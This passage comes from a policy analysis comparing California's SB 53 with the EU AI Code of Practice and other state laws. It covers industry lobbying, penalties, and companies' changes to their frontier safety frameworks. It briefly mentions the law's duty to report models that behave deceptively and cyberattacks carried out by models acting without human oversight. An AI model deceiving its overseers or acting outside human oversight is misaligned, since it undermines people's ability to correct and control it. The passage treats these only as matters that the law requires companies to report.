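OpenAI was already working with the federal center, so it would have qualified almost at once. Lehane argued that this would avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules. He also said that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, because some of the work requires sensitive information and expertise in national security.

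There was a reasonable case for the European half of the request. On several points, such as outside evaluation and deciding whether a risk is acceptable, a company that follows the Code has to do more than SB 53 requires. Making it prove much the same thing twice creates extra work and may add little safety.

But a company can sign the Code without following it, and California would have had to rely on the AI Office to notice a violation, a year before the office could impose fines. Californians might also have lost the right to read the companies' frameworks, because the Code doesn't require companies to publish them in full. The federal half of the request was even weaker, because an agreement to let an agency test models doesn't commit a company to any particular safeguard. Lehane's point about testing also didn't address much of the bill, which was mainly about making companies publish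 and follow their own plans.

California did not adopt the proposal. Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks later without any clause that accepts the Code.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) took the letter as a sign that the Brussels effect might soon reach American state capitals. The letter fits part of Bradford's theory, because a company preparing to comply with EU rules asked its home government to take account of them. However, Lehane asked California to excuse companies from its own duties if they had accepted European ones, not to write European duties into its law. Trade lawyers would call this recognition, and it can leave the home state with weaker rules than it would otherwise have had.

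OpenAI didn't present the idea as European either. In a public summary the next day, OpenAI (2025) called for state rules to match national standards and, "by virtue of US leadership", emerging global ones.

The company has since become friendlier to state rules. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed the shared approach of California, New York and Illinois as a route to a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

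### Does any state accept EU compliance?

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both let state officials accept equivalent federal rules in place of their own incident-reporting rules. Neither appears to have a similar clause for EU rules. A company that reports an incident to the AI Office therefore still has to report it in California, and from January in New York, if the incident meets that state's definition.

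Illinois went further with SB 315. State officials must identify federal rules that are at least as strict on incident reporting, risk mitigation or audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead. But this process also excludes European rules.

A different Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have accepted the Code. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The protection would have applied if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

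A developer with a broadly similar protocol could instead have met the bill's conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation.

| Law or bill | Accepts federal rules or agreements | Accepts EU rules |
|---|---|---|
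| SB 53 | Yes, for incident reports | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Yes, for incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for incident reports, risk mitigation and audits | No |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not passed) | Yes, through an agreement with an agency | Yes |

SB 3444 offered the same two alternatives that Lehane had proposed to Newsom, and OpenAI backed the bill (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). This pair of alternatives is unusual enough that the clause probably came from OpenAI's proposal or from people who knew it, though the company's support doesn't prove that it helped write the bill.

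This is the clearest use of the Code in any of these American texts, and it was meant to help protect companies from lawsuits. But signing the Code is voluntary, so it isn't obvious what a developer would have had to do to "be bound" by it, or what would have happened if the developer later withdrew. The bill stalled, and the Illinois General Assembly's bill record, *SB3444*, shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026.

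### Is California following Brussels?

Some lawyers think so. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* announced the "Return of the Brussels Effect" and said that California's new transparency laws would look strikingly familiar to companies that knew the AI Act. Its first example, a law that makes some chatbots tell users they aren't human, is poor evidence of European influence because California passed a law on disclosing bots in 2018, three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung thought "California Effect" would be the better name for this kind of rule.

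In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine also wrote that California had "followed suit", as it had when it passed a privacy law after the GDPR. But Fine found that the two AI laws share little beyond their general purpose. The AI Act covers a wide range of AI developers and users, whereas SB 53 covers a handful of companies. The AI Act also sets detailed requirements for data quality and documentation that SB 53 lacks.

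Fine probably understates the likeness, because many of these contrasts involve the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which have a different purpose from SB 53. The Code is much closer to SB 53. The law firm Freshfields noted that the two regimes have similar requirements for risk management, documentation and incident reporting.

A similarity at that level doesn't show that one side copied the other, as Siegmann and Anderljung warned. The privacy precedent shows that California is willing to learn from Europe, but not that it did so with its frontier AI law.

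### Is California now the exporter?

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then copied much of its text, and Illinois followed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to CSIS.

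The later laws reuse so much of California's text that they are a stronger case of de jure spread than anything connecting SB 53 to Brussels.

Jon Iwry, a fellow at Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, described SB 53 as a possible American version of the Brussels effect. He pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, which gives the state unusual influence over the industry. But in Bradford's theory, the EU's power comes mainly from its consumers, who are unlikely to move. Companies can leave a state whose rules they dislike, and Iwry acknowledged that some might.

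Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that a state would take its rules from Europe and that companies bound by the state law would want other lawmakers to match it. Companies' support for the same text in New York is close to the second part of that prediction. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, also called for a federal transparency law when it published its compliance framework. There is much less evidence for the first part.

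There is less evidence of Californian influence abroad. *California Dreaming*, a commentary by the Singapore law firm TSMP, told businesses in Asia that a "Sacramento Effect" would shape AI products far beyond the United States. It argued that California's laws don't simply mirror the AI Act and are stricter in some narrow areas. The "Sacramento Effect" was mostly a forecast about how companies would behave, not a claim that Asian governments had copied SB 53.

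California may already have made a small difference in Europe. OpenAI uses the same framework document for California and the EU, and California requires it to publish that document, so its European customers can read it too.

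## Did AI companies steer both sides toward what they already did?

AI companies only partly steered both sides toward what they already did. California's lawmakers openly built SB 53 on existing company practice, and trade groups then won many changes to the bill. A few of those changes brought it closer to company practice, but most made it less demanding. The law also made companies' voluntary promises legally binding, and the trade groups opposed the bill to the end.

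### Copying and steering

Lawmakers may have copied company practice simply because it already existed. Anyone writing a safety law has good reason to start from documents that several companies have already produced. Evidence of copying would be statements by lawmakers crediting company practice, or provisions that match company documents older than the bill.

Steering is a stronger claim: that companies worked to make the law match what they already did. Showing it would require evidence that a company or trade group asked for a change and that lawmakers then made it, plus some reason to think they wouldn't have made it anyway. The change would also have to bring the law closer to existing practice. Getting a fine reduced, for example, influences the law but doesn't make it more like a company's own safety policy.

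A law can also end up close to company practice because stricter bills fail. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. SB 1047, the clearest example, faced pressure from 165 industry-side opponents before Newsom vetoed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Wiener therefore knew what companies would fight before he rewrote SB 53, and may have left some of it out without being asked.

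### What lawmakers took from company practice

There is good evidence that lawmakers copied what AI companies already did. SB 53's findings describe publishing frameworks as an existing "industry best practice". They add that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and conclude that reporting has to be mandatory and standardised.

The bill's supporters described it the same way. In a July 2025 letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the sponsors wrote that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Encode AI (2025), one of the sponsors, said the bill codified commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, said much the same and added that the law would "establish a level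 playing field".

In a letter of support that the committee quoted in September, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The company also preferred the bill's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

All these people were trying to get the bill passed and signed, so they had a reason to make it sound undemanding. But the committee's own explanation of the capability thresholds, which relied on documents from Google and OpenAI, also supports the claim that the bill followed what companies already did. That claim is weaker for the rest of the law. Wiener's office called the duty to report deceptive models a world first, so that duty can't have come from existing company practice.

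The case that Europe copied the companies is about as strong, because the Code's drafters adopted the companies' basic method and some wording from the Seoul commitments. Companies also had good access to the drafters, but the Code still requires external evaluation, which industry bodies had called burdensome.

### What the trade groups asked for and got

On 12 July 2025, four days after Wiener rewrote the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups sent him a long list of objections. The Assembly committee quoted much of their letter. This table compares their requests with the bill as it stood on 5 September.

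| Request in July | Bill on 5 September |
|---|---|
| Rely on existing model cards, with only high-level summaries | Granted |
| Count harm only from a single incident, not from a "scheme, or course of conduct" | Granted |
| Exclude public information, federal operations and harm the model didn't materially contribute to | Granted |
| Stop treating contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules | Granted |
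| Punish false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Partly granted, with an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Allow more time to investigate incidents | Mostly refused, but developers may amend their reports |
| Exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats | Mostly refused, but cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
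| Give companies 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty | Refused |
| Cover models by their risk, not their developer's size | Refused |

The committee attributed the September cuts to opposition concerns, so this much overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The change to model reports is the best evidence of steering. The groups wanted the law to rely on "existing transparency practices such as model cards", with a summary of evaluations and of any third-party involvement. The final act largely does this. Anthropic had proposed something similar five days before the groups' letter and may deserve some of the credit, but either way, the law followed what companies were already doing, as they had asked.

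Most of the other changes are evidence that AI companies had influence, but not that they steered the rules toward what they already did. Leaving out contractors, for example, narrowed the law without making it more like any company's safety policy.

### The three largest cuts

In July the committee persuaded Wiener to require yearly independent audits from 2030, but the requirement was gone by September. The trade groups couldn't have asked for its removal in their July letter, because they wrote the letter before the committee's amendments. The committee had already delayed the audits until 2030 because of worries that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for their work, so those worries alone don't explain the removal. The committee's analysis doesn't record who asked for the removal.

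**Penalties.** The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the Public Press counts this among the ways Wiener's bill became weaker. The full scale of penalties is less one-sided:

| Violation | After the July hearing | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no serious danger | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | Up to $1 million |
| Knowing but with no serious danger, or unknowing but dangerous | Up to $100,000 | Up to $1 million |
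| Knowing and dangerous, first time | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |

Only repeat offenders in the most serious category benefit from the lower maximum. A company that unknowingly files a report late now faces a higher maximum than before and has no right to fix the problem first, though the penalty must still reflect how serious the violation was. The trade groups complained about this in September, citing a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error", so they are very unlikely to have written this part of the bill.

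**Internal use.** The trade groups probably also influenced the switch from publishing assessments of internal use to filing confidential summaries, since they had objected to detailed public disclosure in general. But even the duty to file summaries had little precedent in what companies already did.

The Public Press also mistakenly lists the right to redact trade secrets among the late concessions. The 8 July bill already allowed such redactions.

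### What the lobbying records show

Public lobbying figures show how much companies spent but not what they asked for. According to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, Google more than $3.5 million, Anthropic more than $200,000, and OpenAI more than $155,000.

These lobbying totals cover more than SB 53. The Public Press wrote that Anthropic spent $200,000 to influence that law, but CalMatters reports about the same amount for all the company's lobbying of state representatives. The trade groups TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each spent nearly $200,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, but both were lobbying on many bills.

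Google had spent $10 million in 2024, when it was fighting both AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. The drop in 2025 might mean SB 53 worried the company less than SB 1047 had, but its 2024 spending against the journalism bill could explain much of the difference.

Accounts of direct contact are more useful. The Public Press reports that Wiener wrote to several AI companies in the summer of 2025 to ask for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill". His staff acknowledged that he talked with TechNet before the vote and that Anthropic gave "technical assistance". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblower protections because they feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. Encode AI co-sponsored the bill, so Gandhi's account is strong evidence that companies sought to narrow those protections.

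The Public Press also asked for legislative records that might show who was behind the September changes. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but, citing a legal exemption, no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details. Outsiders can therefore compare the requests with the results but can see very little of the bargaining.

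### Company pressure in New York

The pressure on New York's RAISE Act was more public. State Senator Gounardes, one of its sponsors, told the Public Press that the sponsors had "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists while they negotiated the final text, and confirmed that Governor Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements before Hochul's decision and sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill.

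Companies were also building a longer-term presence in New York. Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

Of the 79 letters that legislators received, 73 supported the bill, which makes it harder to explain the rewrite as a response to general opinion. But Hochul had other reasons to want the same rules as California, so company pressure may not have been decisive.

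By copying SB 53, New York also adopted concessions that trade groups had won in Sacramento, such as the exemption for lawful activity by the federal government. It also lost the June bill's coverage of the theft of a model's weights before anyone was hurt, which the sponsors had included deliberately. In City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Gounardes said that technology and venture capital interests had been trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws".

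On one important point, the final text is further from the companies' promises than the June bill was. The June bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases resembled the companies' promise in Seoul not to release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. The two differ because companies choose their own thresholds, whereas a court could have decided what was unreasonable under the bill. Even so, companies that wanted the law to match their promises would have asked for a narrower ban, and the text they preferred has none.

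Similarly, in Brussels, the final Code requires less publication than companies had promised in Seoul. Industry pressure could explain why the rules became lighter in both places, but a wish to match existing promises could not.

### Evidence against steering

**The trade groups never supported SB 53.** Two organisations opposed it outright in July, and five did by September. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two others said in both months that they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last changes. Groups that are still bargaining also have a reason to stay opposed until the vote. Their opposition shows that they didn't get everything they wanted, but it is weak evidence about how much they influenced the bill.

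**Companies disagreed with one another.** Anthropic endorsed the bill. In TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, a Meta spokesperson called the bill "a step in that direction", meaning toward balanced regulation. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept federal agreements or the EU Code instead. Even the trade groups' July letter had a section on "competing viewpoints in industry".

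Some AI companies may not have wanted any frontier AI law. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. That same summer, Meta put $20 million into a committee supporting candidates who favoured less AI regulation. Both companies seem to have preferred fewer rules to rules modelled on their own policies.

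Anthropic's position fits the steering claim best. It had published its own proposal, helped with the bill and then supported it. The committee did not list Anthropic as a supporter in July but did in September, after the cuts. This doesn't show that Anthropic demanded any of the cuts in exchange for its support.

California's law made companies' voluntary safety policies enforceable. Before 2026, a company that broke its own policy mostly risked its reputation, but now the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty. The words "comply with" were added to the bill alongside the September cuts. Companies that only wanted a law to describe their existing practices would have had no reason to ask for that requirement.

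The $1 million penalty is small, though. CalMatters puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the company took in $1 million in less than three minutes. Even the abandoned $10 million maximum would have equaled less than half an hour of revenue. The AI Act's cap of 3% of turnover would be about $6 billion for a company of that size. A Californian penalty would probably matter more for the publicity than for the money, unless the state found many violations at once.

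### Have safety frameworks improved since January?

SB 53 has applied for eleven months, but nobody appears to have scored the same companies' frameworks on the same criteria before and after it took effect. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline. It assessed twelve frameworks in December 2025, just before the law applied, using 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Repeating that assessment now would be the most direct test of whether the law changed the frameworks.

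*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most detailed study from that year, collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. It counted changes as material if they altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, who was responsible for it, or what the company would disclose.

Zhu found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. He then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn about each change.

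| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes that the account didn't clearly identify | 64% |
| Changes that the account didn't mention even in general terms | 30% |
| Weakened commitments not clearly identified | 70% |
| Strengthened commitments not clearly identified | 52% |

These figures don't show that SB 53 made frameworks weaker. The main results combine versions from before and after the law, and the method counts a minor change the same as a major one. An AI model did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed many of its decisions, but no other person coded the changes independently. Zhu has published the data, so someone could compare the rate of weakening before and after January 2026.

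His study also points to a gap in the law, which requires a company to justify material changes to its framework but not to list them. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026 and includes an itemised list of changes. Readers can't check that list, because the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal that hosts the framework. Anthropic has published full marked-up comparisons of each revision to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, which is more than California requires.

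The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This suggests that legal duties pushed companies to write more down, though it can't separate California's effect from Europe's. The institute also thought the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

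I found no comparable study of model reports, but there have been public disputes about individual releases. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. When the newsletter asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model.

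SB 53 may not settle such a case. It requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but each company explains in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed that much.

A week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk based on its own tests. Controlplane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation*, a critical commentary, argued that within six weeks of the law taking effect, the industry had failed to follow its own rules. Model Republic points out that no independent body can resolve a dispute over a company's commitments before a model comes out. California's Attorney General could act afterward, but doesn't appear to have brought a case under SB 53 so far.

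### Does the law prevent backsliding or let companies write the rules?

Anthropic argued in its letter that without SB 53, companies with increasingly powerful models could have "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. If one company saves time by testing less, its rivals lose ground unless they do the same. A law that requires every large developer to publish a framework and follow it reduces that pressure.

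Making existing practice compulsory is arguably worthwhile even if the law adds nothing new, because a company covered by SB 53 can no longer stop publishing a framework, or quietly ignore the one it has, without breaking the law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in a paper on why SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. It objects that the law sets no minimum standards and has no regular way to check whether a company keeps its promises. The group argues that a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant, or drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy.

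The group's example of an almost empty framework is extreme. The law requires large developers to describe their approach to ten topics, and a company that had nothing to say about most of them would attract attention from journalists, customers and probably the Attorney General. The fuller frameworks of 2026 also suggest that companies haven't responded to the law by writing as little as possible.

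But the group is right about the content of the promises. SB 53 does much more to prevent companies from secretly abandoning commitments than from openly weakening them. Public criticism is the main deterrent to open weakening, and Zhu's results suggest that outsiders will often have trouble spotting the changes.

Anthropic keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the document California requires it to follow, so it can weaken the policy without changing its obligations under that document. It still can't make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute has already urged Anthropic to reverse changes in version 3.0 of the policy.

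The law therefore does more to stop companies from abandoning safety frameworks than to keep those frameworks strong. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each changed commitment. This would make weakening easier to see and place little burden on companies, but they would still decide how much to promise.
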